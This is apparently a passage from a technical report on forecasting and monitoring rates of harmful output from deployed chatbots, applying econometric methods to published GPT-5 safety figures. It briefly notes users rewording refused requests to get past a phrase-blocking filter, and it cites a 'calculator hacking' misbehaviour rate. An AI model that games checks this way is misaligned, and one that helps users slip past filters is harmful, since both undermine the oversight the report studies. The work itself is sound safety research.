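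*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests an alarm of this kind on a model that answers questions. Because human labels are scarce, a second language model helps judge the answers. From step 200, the test includes harder questions that the first model can't answer. The false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step. With one of the judging models, the average time to alarm was about 519 steps with a fixed setting and 498 with one that adapted to the data. An alarm for misbehaviour that occurs a few times per 100,000 responses would need far more data, because such misbehaviour is much rarer than wrong answers to hard questions.

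False alarms also increase if the true rate varies from week to week for ordinary reasons, such as school holidays. Suppose the rate still averages 10 per 100,000 but has a standard deviation of 3 between weeks. If the weekly rates follow a gamma distribution, a common choice, the count reaches 16 in 11% of normal weeks instead of 5%. Raising the limit to 19 events reduces false alarms to 4%, but the alarm then catches a doubled rate only 54% of the time if that rate varies by the same proportion.

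Such variation seems to be substantial. Williams and colleagues found that, in weekly rates from ChatGPT traffic, the median variation within a single model's deployment was greater than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. OpenAI also changed system prompts during these deployments, so some of the apparent noise may have been real breaks. A developer who records the date of every such change can check whether an alarm follows one.

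A third source of alarms is a bad forecast. If the true rate was 15 from the first day, an alarm set for a forecast of 10 will sound 43% of the time, even though nothing has changed since release. When correcting the next forecast, it matters little whether the rate changed or the forecast was wrong from the start, but an engineer looking for the update that caused the problem needs to know which happened.

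#### Correcting after an alarm

Using the count that set off the alarm as the new forecast overcorrects, because the alarm selects weeks with high counts. If the true rate has risen to 15, the weeks that set off the alarm average 18.6. If the rate is still 10, they average 17.1, so a false alarm would lead the developer to raise the forecast by about 70% even though the rate had not changed. This bias is a version of the winner's curse. As when picking the safest of several models, the remedy is to grade a fresh sample after the alarm and base the correction on that sample alone.

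### Nine corrected forecasts for GPT-5.4

Two intercept corrections can be tried on real safety rates from the published deployment simulation results. The corrected forecasts below were calculated from those results using methods chosen after the outcomes were known, and were not made by Williams and colleagues. The forecasts cover the nine categories of disallowed content for which the paper gives replay and production rates for successive models.

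The first correction applies the previous forecast's error to the new forecast. The GPT-5.2 forecast for harassment was too low by a factor of 1.92. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by 1.92 gives 70.0, compared with an outcome of 63.4.

The second correction scales the previous production rate by the change that the simulation shows between the two models:

forecast = GPT-5.2's production rate × (GPT-5.4's replay rate / GPT-5.2's replay rate)

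Both replay rates come from GPT-5.2's conversations. For harassment, the forecast is 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4.

This calculation depends on knowing which run each replay rate in a pair comes from. The paper's table doesn't name the runs. For harassment, for example, it gives only "37.6 → 36.5". The second figure is the GPT-5.4 forecast, because it matches the forecasts listed elsewhere in the paper. The first is almost certainly the rate from GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations, because the paper's charts include such a run and the earlier GPT-5.2 forecast was 29.2.

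All rates in the table are per 100,000 responses. The typical error is the geometric mean of the nine multiplicative errors.

| | Outcome | Uncorrected | Error carried forward | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 216.1 | 81.4 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 70.0 | 54.4 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 16.2 | 31.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 63.9 | 15.1 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 13.8 |
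| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Typical error | | 1.48x | 2.52x | 1.39x |

Carrying the error forward did worse than a persistence forecast, which has a typical error of 1.65x. It improved on the uncorrected forecast only for harassment.

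#### Why harassment gained and self-harm lost

The rule |d| > s/√k accounts for the difference. The next table shows each outcome divided by its forecast, which is the factor that would have corrected the forecast.

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 3.85 | 0.67 |

The harassment forecasts were too low by nearly the same factor in all three releases. In natural logarithms, the errors average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average is about twelve times the standard deviation, so even a single past error is a good correction. The self-harm errors average 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.94, so correcting by one of them adds far more noise than the bias it removes. Three releases are too few to estimate these figures well, but the difference between the two categories is very large.

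The self-harm correction is also based on very few flagged responses. If the replay covered about 200,000 responses, the GPT-5.2 forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 represents two flagged responses. The 95% interval for the simulated rate is 0.1 to 3.6 per 100,000, so the correction factor could have been between 1.4 and about 41. The harassment forecast came from about 58 flagged responses, which gives a correction factor between 1.5 and 2.5.

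Chance does not fully explain the error. Self-harm and violent wrongdoing were both less than a quarter as common when GPT-5.2 replayed GPT-5.1's conversations as when it replayed its own. For violent wrongdoing, this difference did not recur with GPT-5.4, and the uncorrected forecast was exactly right. Correcting that forecast for the earlier error therefore made it four times the actual rate.

#### Why scaling did better

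The scaled forecast can also be written as

forecast = GPT-5.4's replay rate × (GPT-5.2's production rate / GPT-5.2's replay rate)

The fraction in brackets is GPT-5.2's environment factor. Scaling by it corrects for this part of the previous error, but not the part caused by a change in requests. For self-harm, the environment factor was 0.81, and the corrected forecast of 4.4 was closer to the outcome than the original 5.5. On a logarithmic scale, the method is a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept from the latest release, so it avoids fitting a slope to three points.

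Scaling assumes that the simulation distorts both models' behaviour by the same factor. This is reasonable if, for example, the replay software leaves out a feature that affects both models equally, but not if the new model uses its tools in a way the old one didn't. The paper doesn't give GPT-5.2's own replay rate for calculator hacking, so we can't tell whether scaling would have reduced the 21x error there.

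The evidence that scaling helps is weak. Scaling improved four of the nine forecasts, worsened four and left the extremism forecast unchanged. Excluding extremism, which has tiny counts, the typical error is 1.24x with scaling and 1.32x without correction.

Repeating the calculation for GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.1 as the previous model, gives typical errors of 2.11x uncorrected, 2.41x with the error carried forward and 1.86x with scaling. The three methods rank in the same order as for GPT-5.4, but persistence is more accurate than all of them, with a typical error of 1.49x, because most of the production rates changed little.

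Averaging past errors helps here, as it did with British wages. Correcting the GPT-5.4 forecasts by the average of the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 errors in each category reduces the typical error from 2.52x to 1.62x. That is still worse than no correction, because two errors are too few to average out so much noise.

Scaling also remains usable after a major change to the simulation, like the one OpenAI made after its GPT-5.5 forecasts. An old forecast error no longer helps predict the next one, but a developer can run the current model through the new simulation and calculate a new environment factor before the next release.

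Any such correction also carries mistakes in the latest data into the forecast. A scaled forecast based on the miscopied GPT-5.2 rate of fabricated facts would have been too low by a factor of 3.6, even with a perfect simulation. A wrong number at the forecast origin looks just like a location shift, so it is worth checking the data before correcting for a break.

### Borrowing the size of a shift from similar cases

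An intercept correction needs at least one error from after the break. Sometimes a developer knows that a break is coming but has no such error yet, for example on the day before a chatbot gains the ability to send email. Donor-adjusted forecasting estimates the size of the shift from similar events in the past, called donors. Its basic formula is

adjusted forecast = ordinary forecast + Σ wⱼ · αⱼ

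where αⱼ is the shift that followed past event j and wⱼ is the weight of that event.

Suppose that three earlier tool launches multiplied a misbehaviour rate by 1.5, 2 and 3. Averaging the logarithms of these factors with equal weights gives an expected factor of 2.08, the cube root of 9. An ordinary forecast of 20 per 100,000 becomes 42. If the developer thinks the email tool is most like the first launch and uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the factor falls to 1.88 and the forecast to 38.

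The method reduces the expected squared error under a condition much like the one for intercept correction. Suppose past shifts have an average size m and a standard deviation v, and the developer has measured J of them accurately. The expected squared error is m² + v² + s² without an adjustment, and v²(1 + 1/J) + s² after adjusting by the average of the J shifts. The adjustment therefore helps if |m| > v/√J. Using more past shifts makes the average more precise, but the v² term remains because the next shift will have its own size.

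Simulations in *Minimizing post-shock forecasting error through aggregation of outside information* (2020) show the effect of this spread. When the standard deviation of the shifts was 5, adjusting by a simple average of past shifts reduced the typical distance between forecast and outcome from 49 to 16. With a standard deviation of 50, the distance fell from 59 to 40. With a standard deviation of 100, it fell only from 83 to 73, a difference within the margin of error. In that last case, weighting the donors by similarity gave a distance of 89, slightly worse than the 83 with no adjustment.

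The choice of weights can matter more than the decision to adjust. *postshock* (Wang and Eck, 2026) presents software that picks the weights automatically. The analyst chooses features that describe each event just before it happened, and the software finds non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted donors resemble the new case. In a forecast for the oil company ConocoPhillips, which used five donors from 2008 and 2014, the software gave 64% of the weight to one donor, 36% to another and none to the other three. This adjustment raised the forecast from 39.1 to 39.8, whereas equal weights would have raised it to 44.7.

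Wang and Eck note several limits. The software adds the same amount at every forecast horizon, although a real shift may grow or fade. The proof that donors can reduce the expected error covers a narrower set of models than the software supports. The software also doesn't check that the matching features were available at the forecast origin, so the analyst has to.

The nine GPT-5 categories offer a rough test of borrowing across cases. Within most categories, the simulation's errors changed a lot from one release to the next. But averaged over all nine on a logarithmic scale, the forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.33 for GPT-5.1, 1.42 for GPT-5.2 and 1.34 for GPT-5.4. Averaging largely cancelled the noise in individual categories and left a shared shift.

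If a developer had multiplied all nine GPT-5.4 forecasts by the GPT-5.2 average of 1.42, the typical error would have fallen from 1.48x to 1.42x. Doing the same one release earlier would have reduced it from 2.11x to 2.04x. These gains are small, and they too were calculated after the fact. But a correction based on any single category other than harassment would have been much worse.

Donors for a new product feature are harder to find. A company may have launched only a few comparable tools, each with a different model and grader, so the measured shifts differ for reasons unrelated to the tools. The weights then depend largely on the developer's judgement about which launches were similar. For an ability that no earlier model had, there may be no donor.

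## Choosing how much history to use

To correct for a break, a developer has to know roughly when it happened. Often the only evidence is a series of weekly rates that go up and down, and the developer has to decide how many to use. The more weeks the developer averages, the less chance variation is left in the forecast, but the older weeks may reflect users, tools or a system prompt that have since changed.

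### From the mean to the latest value

The historical mean forecasts the next rate as the average of all T rates observed so far:

forecast = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T) / T

A persistence forecast uses only the latest rate:

forecast = y_T

Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, describes the mean and persistence as the two extremes of forecasting a series from its own past. According to *Exponential Smoothing*, a textbook chapter, the mean has low variance but may have a large bias, and persistence has the opposite problem.

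Simple exponential smoothing lies between them. It moves each forecast part of the way towards the latest outcome:

next forecast = last forecast + α × (latest rate − last forecast)

The constant α is between 0 and 1. In an example from *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, α is 0.3, the last forecast was 128 and the outcome was 133, so the next forecast is 128 + 0.3 × 5 = 129.5. Adding a fraction α of the last error amounts to a partial intercept correction in every period. The latest rate gets a weight of α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on, so the method is the same as persistence when α = 1. If the true rate is stable, a smoothed forecast is about as noisy as a plain average of (2 − α)/α weeks, which is three weeks for α = 0.5 and nine for α = 0.2.

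Suppose a model misbehaves in 9, 11, 10, 12, 8 and 10 of every 100,000 responses in the first six weeks. An update then doubles the average rate from 10 to 20. The table shows the forecast for each later week, based on the weeks before it. Smoothing uses α = 0.5 and starts from the first week's rate.

| Week | Actual rate | Historical mean | Persistence | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 10.0 | 10 | 9.8 |
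| 8 | 19 | 11.6 | 21 | 15.4 |
| 9 | 20 | 12.5 | 19 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 22 | 13.3 | 20 | 18.6 |
| 11 | 18 | 14.2 | 22 | 20.3 |
| 12 | 20 | 14.5 | 18 | 19.1 |

All three methods miss the jump in week 7. Over the next five weeks, the average error is 6.6 for the historical mean, 2.6 for smoothing and 2.2 for persistence. In weeks 2 to 6, before the update, the order is reversed, with average errors of 1.3 for the historical mean, 1.5 for smoothing and 2.2 for persistence. Persistence has the same error in both periods because it always repeats one week's noise. Smoothing halves the remaining gap each week, and by weeks 11 and 12 it is more accurate than persistence.

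None of these methods can predict that a rate will keep rising. A damped trend can, because it tracks a level and a trend separately:

level = α × latest rate + (1 − α) × (old level + φ × old trend)

trend = β × (level − old level) + (1 − β) × φ × old trend

forecast h weeks ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

The constant β controls how quickly the trend changes, and φ, which is below 1, makes the trend fade. If the level is 20 and the trend is 2 a week, a forecast without fading reaches 40 after ten weeks. With φ = 0.8, the forecast reaches 27 after ten weeks and never exceeds 28.

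A trend method can treat a single jump as the start of a rise. If a steady rate of 10 jumps to 20 and stays there, a damped trend with α = β = 0.5 and φ = 0.8 catches up sooner than simple smoothing but then overshoots. Its successive forecasts are 17.0, 20.7, 22.0 and 21.9, compared with 15.0, 17.5, 18.8 and 19.4 for simple smoothing.

### A controlled test of level shifts

We can rarely tell from a real series how a break affected a forecast, because we can't observe the same series without the break. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating pairs of artificial series that were identical until a chosen month, when one shifted to a new level. The shift was three times the typical standard deviation of the series. The researchers generated 300 monthly series of 144 observations each, forecast the last 18 months with three methods, and repeated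 the experiment five times.

Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS chooses a form of exponential smoothing, which may include a trend and a seasonal pattern, and fits it to the whole history. NHITS is a neural network that used only the latest 18 observations in this test. The table shows how much the shift increased each method's error, in units of Seasonal Naive's typical error on the past data. Without a shift, the errors were 1.01 for Seasonal Naive, 0.81 for AutoETS and 0.72 for NHITS.

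| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

An old break no longer affects a method that uses only recent data, while it still makes AutoETS slightly less accurate. But when the break was six months old, AutoETS did much better than Seasonal Naive and NHITS. Seasonal Naive was still copying months from before the break, and NHITS's 18 observations mixed old and new levels. A method with a fixed window can therefore do badly until the break is older than the window. With only one month of data after the break, all three methods did badly.

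Sprangers and colleagues work for the company that develops the software, and they tested one size of shift on one family of artificial series. The series were 12 years long, far longer than any chatbot's record. AutoETS may handle breaks less well when it has only a few months of data to choose its settings from.

### When data from before the break still help

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that discarding all the data from before a break is often a mistake, even when the date of the break is known. A few older observations add some bias, but they can reduce the noise by more.

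The simplest case is a forecast that averages v₂ weeks from after the break and v₁ weeks from before it. If the shift has size d and the weekly noise has variance s², the expected squared error is

s² + [v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)]² × d² + s² / (v₁ + v₂)

The second term is the squared bias from the old weeks. The third is the noise in the average, which falls as the developer adds weeks from either side of the break. In this case, Pesaran and Timmermann's formula for the best share of old data is

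v₁ / (v₁ + v₂) = s² / (2 × v₂ × d²)

If the result is 1 or more, the developer should use all the old data. The table applies this to the small shift used earlier to test intercept corrections, 3 per 100,000, with s = 4.

| Weeks since the break | Best number of old weeks | Expected squared error with that number | With no old weeks | With 50 old weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 24.9 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
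| 2 | 2 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 24.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 |

In the first week after the break, using old data reduces the expected squared error by more than a fifth. By the fourth week, whether the developer keeps one old week or none makes little difference, but keeping all 50 is clearly worse. After a shift of 10, even one old week would make the forecast worse from the start.

Pesaran and Timmermann proved the general result for regressions, under the simplifying assumption that the predictors are independent of the noise. Old data are more useful if the break is small, if it happened recently, or if the series became noisier afterwards.

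The formula requires the date and size of the break, which are hard to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared methods in 5,000 simulations per setting. In one set of simulations, a break came after 75 of 100 observations and changed how strongly one variable predicted another, by half (a small break) or by a factor of two (a large one). The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error from using all 100 observations.

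| Method | No break | Small break | Large break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only data after the break, with the date known | – | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Only data after the estimated break | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| The window that best forecast the last 25 observations | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Average of the forecasts from all windows | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The last method makes a separate forecast from each possible window, from the whole series down to the latest ten observations, and averages them, so it doesn't require a date for the break. Recent observations count most because they appear in every window. Averaging worked best after a small break, which is hard to date. After a large break, dating it and discarding the older data worked better. Using estimates of the break's date and size to calculate how much older data to keep was usually slightly worse than discarding all of it, because errors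 in those estimates carried over into the calculation.

When only the noise changed, with its standard deviation quadrupling after observation 75, discarding the earlier data increased the squared error by 17%, even if it was known when the change happened. A developer who sees weekly rates start to vary more around the same average should keep using the data from earlier weeks.

Describing past breaks accurately doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) fitted two models to monthly UK output in 2019 and 2020, which included the pandemic lockdowns. The first predicted each month from the one before and fitted the lockdowns very badly. The second added seven adjustments for sudden changes and fitted the lockdowns well. But from January 2021 to June 2022, the first model forecast well and the second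 very badly. This happened because large shifts push a simple model's estimates towards those of a persistence forecast, which predicts that next month will equal this month.

### Old questions and new questions

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested how quickly results for language models go out of date. They used 12 datasets in which every question has a date, such as the publication date of a medical article or the day a court decided a case. They tested 19 open models on the questions, counting versions with and without written-out reasoning separately. They then calculated each model's accuracy by year and, for ten of the datasets, by month, and used earlier scores to forecast the next period's score.

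Scores on older questions gave worse forecasts. The errors grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight, and from one month to 48, but the scores didn't suddenly become useless at any age. The largest errors grew most. But accuracy didn't always fall over time. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna were worse at matching citations to newer scientific papers, but better at answering questions about newer news articles.

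The next table gives the average error of each forecasting method in percentage points of accuracy. The last column is for LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that is not one of the 12 datasets. Its data cover 28 models and 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025.

| | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Linear trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
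| Damped trend | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| ARIMA | 2.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| Simple smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Persistence | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

ARIMA is a family of models that predict a series from its past values and past errors. Chronos-2 is a neural network trained on many other time series, so it can forecast a new one without being fitted to it.

Persistence reduced the average error relative to the historical mean by 35% on yearly data, 20% on monthly data and 45% on LiveCodeBench. The historical mean corresponds to the usual practice of pooling all questions into one score. On yearly data, Chronos-2 was only slightly better than persistence, and the trend methods were worse. On monthly data, every method except the historical mean beat persistence, and simple smoothing was nearly as good as Chronos-2.

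Noise probably explains much of the difference. One of the medical datasets has 10,000 examples a year but only about 740 with a usable date in an average month. For a model that gets 70% right, chance alone would give the yearly score a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and the monthly score 1.7. Persistence carries all of that noise into the next forecast, while smoothing averages some of it out.

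LiveCodeBench has even fewer problems a month, yet persistence did best there because the old scores were so far from the new ones. The models' training data may have included some of the older problems, which would inflate the old scores. When Thomas and colleagues used only problems from after each model's training cutoff, persistence still reduced the error by 39%.

A better forecast of a score doesn't always help to choose between models. If one month's questions are unusually hard, every model's forecast will be too high by a similar amount, and the models' ranking won't change. After Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error that all 19 models shared, persistence's advantage over the historical mean on monthly data fell from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2's fell from 38% to 23%. Persistence was worse than the historical mean at picking the best model for the next month, but better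 on yearly data. In one dataset of scientific papers, the historical mean picked a Llama model in all 11 years tested, although a Qwen model was the best in 10 of them.

All these figures are accuracy scores of fixed models, so only the questions changed from one period to the next. A safety forecaster has to predict the misbehaviour rate of a new model that replaces an old one. The results support using recent inputs, but they don't show how well the old model's behaviour predicts the new one's. The scores were also mostly far from zero. A misbehaviour rate of 5 per 100,000 is much noisier relative to its size, which makes a longer history more valuable.

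### Weekly rates within one deployment

The closest evidence on safety rates themselves comes from Williams and colleagues, who found that rates in ChatGPT traffic typically varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. The choice of weeks could therefore matter more than the change of model. The comparison left out GPT-5.4 because its data didn't cover a comparable part of its deployment.

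The researchers drew their conversations from long periods to broaden coverage and reduce the effect of seasonal changes. After seeing the weekly rates, they thought the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the Christmas holidays, and the outcomes came from 12 to 26 March. Even the newest conversations were therefore 40 days old when the outcome period began.

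Changes to the system prompt make the weekly variation hard to interpret. Newer conversations would improve a deployment simulation if a rate moved because people began asking for different things. They would help much less if it moved because OpenAI had changed the system prompt, since the simulation generates new responses and can use the current prompt with old conversations too. A persistence forecast would benefit from newer data in either case because it relies on the old model's measured rate.

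Some of the weekly variation may also be chance. The GPT-5.2 sample of about 200,000 conversations averages roughly 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates came from this sample, an average week would have about 72 responses with fabricated facts but only 1.3 with unsafe help on self-harm. About one week in four would have no self-harm cases, even if the true rate never changed.

The best window can therefore differ between categories. Suppose both rates rose by half and the developer has one week of data from after the change. If we count only sampling noise, the best share of old data under Pesaran and Timmermann's formula is about 3% for fabricated facts, so the developer should use only the new week. For self-harm the formula gives a share above 100%, so the developer should average the new week with the whole earlier record.

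The study's persistence forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a compromise of this kind, because they used GPT-5.2 rates averaged over about seven weeks. Rates from GPT-5.2's last week alone would have been more current, but for rare categories they would have depended on one or two flagged responses.

Developers face the same choice across releases: they can use the last model's rate or average the rates of several models. The published production rates for the nine categories of disallowed content allow a small test, calculated here after the outcomes were known. The table gives the typical multiplicative error of three methods. The last method, which follows Pesaran and Timmermann, averages the forecasts from every possible window. For GPT-5.4, these windows cover the previous one, two and three releases.

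| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.49x | 1.65x |
| Mean of all earlier releases | 1.30x | 1.80x |
| Average over windows | 1.35x | 1.64x |

The mean of all earlier releases was the most accurate method for GPT-5.2 and the least accurate for GPT-5.4. The older data helped with GPT-5.2 because several rates that had jumped with GPT-5.1 partly returned to their old level. Many rates then moved further from their GPT-5 level with GPT-5.4, which made the older data misleading. Averaging over windows came close to the better of the other two methods both times. That could be luck, since there are only two releases to compare, but averaging over windows is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tell whether the latest change will last.

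## Where economic forecasting methods fail for AI

Economists developed intercept corrections, smoothing and window averaging for series such as wages and output, which often run for decades. For each kind of misbehaviour, a developer has only one safety rate per release, plus weekly rates while that release is live. The table compares the three kinds of series. The lengths in the last two columns come from the GPT-5 models that Williams and colleagues studied.

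| | Quarterly economic series | Safety rate by release | Weekly safety rate within a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 100 or more | 4 | 4 to 14 |
| When breaks happen | Occasionally | Possibly at every release | When users, prompts or filters change |
| Break date known in advance | Rarely | Yes | Only for the developer's own changes |
| New conditions testable in advance | No | Partly | Partly |

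### Too few releases

Hendry and Mizon argue in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* that reliable inference would be essentially impossible if the process behind a series changed unexpectedly at almost every observation. They think such changes are less frequent in economies. But they may be that frequent in a series with one safety rate per release, because every new model could change the process.

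The production rate for hate was 11.4 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5, 38.0 in GPT-5.1, 17.8 in GPT-5.2 and 39.0 in GPT-5.4. These changes are too large to be due to chance, since even the lowest rate represents about 23 flagged responses. If a forecaster treats the first three rates as draws from one stable distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 95% prediction interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 1 to about 400 per 100,000. With 100 past rates that varied just as much, it would run from 6 to 67.

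Trends across releases are no more helpful. Across the nine categories of disallowed content, there are 18 pairs of consecutive changes between releases. The rate reversed direction in 11 of them, so a forecaster who extrapolated the previous change would have predicted the wrong direction more often than not.

A short series also makes it hard to tell a rare extreme value from a lasting shift. Hendry and Mizon point out that in any distribution with finite variance, a value at least ten standard deviations from the average has a probability of at most 1 in 100. Two independent values that extreme have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, so a second one is strong evidence that the average has moved. An economist can check for a second one in the next quarter's figure, but when a developer compares releases, the next figure comes from a different model.

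### Breaks after the forecast origin

Suppose a misbehaviour rate averages 10 per 100,000 and a change to the product doubles it the day after the developer makes a forecast. The historical mean, a persistence forecast and an intercept-corrected forecast all use data from before the change. If each was unbiased until then, each will now be 10 per 100,000 too low on average. Choosing a different method can reduce the forecast's noise but not this bias.

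Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, state the general rule that no method is robust to unanticipated breaks that occur after the forecast is announced. Methods that economists call robust recover quickly once a break appears in the data. Hendry and Mizon (1999), in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, compare a model that includes long-run economic relationships with a simple rule that next quarter's growth will equal this quarter's. The simple rule works better when the break has already happened, but the two have the same bias when the break comes after the forecast.

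Most central banks rely heavily on structural models, which try to describe how the whole economy works, but almost none of these models predicted the global financial crisis or the recession that followed (Hendry and Mizon, 2012).

Robust methods are still useful in economics because breaks are usually far apart. If a quarterly series has one break in ten years, a persistence forecast misses the shift in one quarter out of 40 and forecasts the other 39 from the current level. A developer who forecasts each release from the last one can't rely on such stable periods, because each forecast is for a new model and any break that model causes comes after the forecast origin.

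### When the developer acts on the forecast

A forecast can also change the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people act on them. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues formalized this problem for machine learning as performative prediction, in which the data depend on the published forecast.

Suppose a new model will produce harassment in 40 of every 100,000 responses if the developer does nothing. The higher the forecast, the more work the developer puts into a fix, so that a forecast of f leads to a rate of

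outcome = 40 / (1 + f/20)

A forecast of 40 leads to an outcome of 13, so the forecaster appears to have been wrong by about 3x, whereas a forecast of 20 leads to an outcome of 20. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, explains that a forecast matching the outcome it leads to exists as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

Release decisions often depend on a threshold instead. Suppose the failure rate is 40 without a filter, the filter would remove three-quarters of the failures, and the developer adds it only if the forecast is above 20. Any forecast above 20 then leads to a rate of 10, and any other forecast leads to 40, so no single forecast can be correct.

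Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the example, the forecaster could announce 19.9 a third of the time and 20.1 the rest. Outcomes would then average 20, almost exactly matching the average forecast, although every forecast would be wrong by a factor of about two. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass every test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

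A developer would do better to forecast what will happen if nobody acts. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes this argument about warning systems in intensive care, which are meant to prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. For a chatbot, the forecast would be "40 per 100,000 without a new filter". The developer can check it after release by grading the model's responses before the filter acts on them. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5 were partly of this kind because they covered the model without its other safeguards.

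If the developer scores the forecast against the filtered rate instead, the mistake carries over into the next release. The forecast was 40 and the outcome was 10, so an intercept correction would multiply the next forecast by 0.25. If the next model also has an unfiltered rate of 40, its corrected forecast will be 10. If the developer relies on that forecast and releases the model without a filter, users will encounter the unfiltered rate of 40.

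#### The Lucas critique

People other than the developer also change their behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policies people expect. A change in policy therefore changes the equations economists were using to predict its effects.

Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, so that

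extra output = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. If people expect 2% inflation, an economist who looks at past data will find that extra output equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. This equation predicts that raising inflation permanently to 4% will raise output permanently by 1%. But people will come to expect 4%, and the extra output will disappear. The equation fitted the old data perfectly and is no guide to the new policy.

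A safety filter can fail in the same way. Suppose a model fails 40 times per 100,000 responses, and 30 of those failures follow requests that contain a certain phrase. Judging from the logs, blocking the phrase should reduce the rate to 10. But if the people behind half of those 30 failures reword their requests and still cause the model to fail, the rate will be 25.

Lucas thought the problem mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts, because people usually adapt slowly and forecasters keep adjusting their models. He credited intercept corrections with making the Wharton model of the US economy's actual forecasts better than those from its published equations. But he warned that some policies, such as an openly temporary tax, change behaviour at once. A chatbot user can reword a refused request in seconds, so a developer can't count on slow adaptation.

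#### Adding the effect of a known change

Hendry and Mizon describe a paradox that arises when someone acts on a forecast. A finance minister gets the best available forecast from a statistical method, dislikes the forecast, and announces a major new policy. Because the method has no policy variables, its forecast stays the same, which nobody would find credible.

One solution is to use a robust forecast to handle unknown breaks, then add a separate estimate of the effect of a known change. That estimate can come from a model that forecasts badly, because its forecasts may fail for reasons unrelated to the known change. Adding the estimate reduces the bias if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect.

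This rule applies to safeguards. If a filter halves a rate, any estimate between no effect and a reduction to a quarter will improve the forecast on a logarithmic scale. An estimate borrowed from another model can fall outside the range that improves the forecast. In OpenAI's simulated office work, the confirmation instructions had almost seven times as large an effect on GPT-5.6 Sol as on GPT-6 Astra, measured on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who applied Sol's reduction to Astra would have done worse than one who ignored the instructions.

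### Changes in measurement

*Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* (Hendry, 2005) lists measurement errors among ten issues that separate a predictable event from a successful forecast. Measurement is a worse problem for safety rates, because a developer may replace the grader, the filters and the system prompt at the same time as the model. Comparing the rates before and after doesn't show which of the four changes caused a jump. Measuring every combination of old and new parts would require testing 16 versions of the system.

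The effect of a change to the grader is the easiest to separate if the developer has kept the old responses. Suppose the old grader flagged 20 of every 100,000 responses from the old model, and the new grader flags 30 of every 100,000 from the new model. When the developer runs the new grader on the old responses, it flags 27 of every 100,000. The grader therefore accounts for a factor of 1.35 in the 1.5x increase, and the change in responses for a factor of only 1.11. A forecaster who treated the whole increase as a location shift would adjust the next forecast for a change in behaviour, even though most of the increase came from the grader.

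The sample of conversations can change too. Williams and colleagues warn that privacy updates could affect which conversations are available for replay. Their sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If many people who discuss sensitive subjects opted out, the measured rate of bad responses on those subjects could fall while the true rate stayed the same. Regrading old responses wouldn't reveal this, because the missing conversations are in neither sample.

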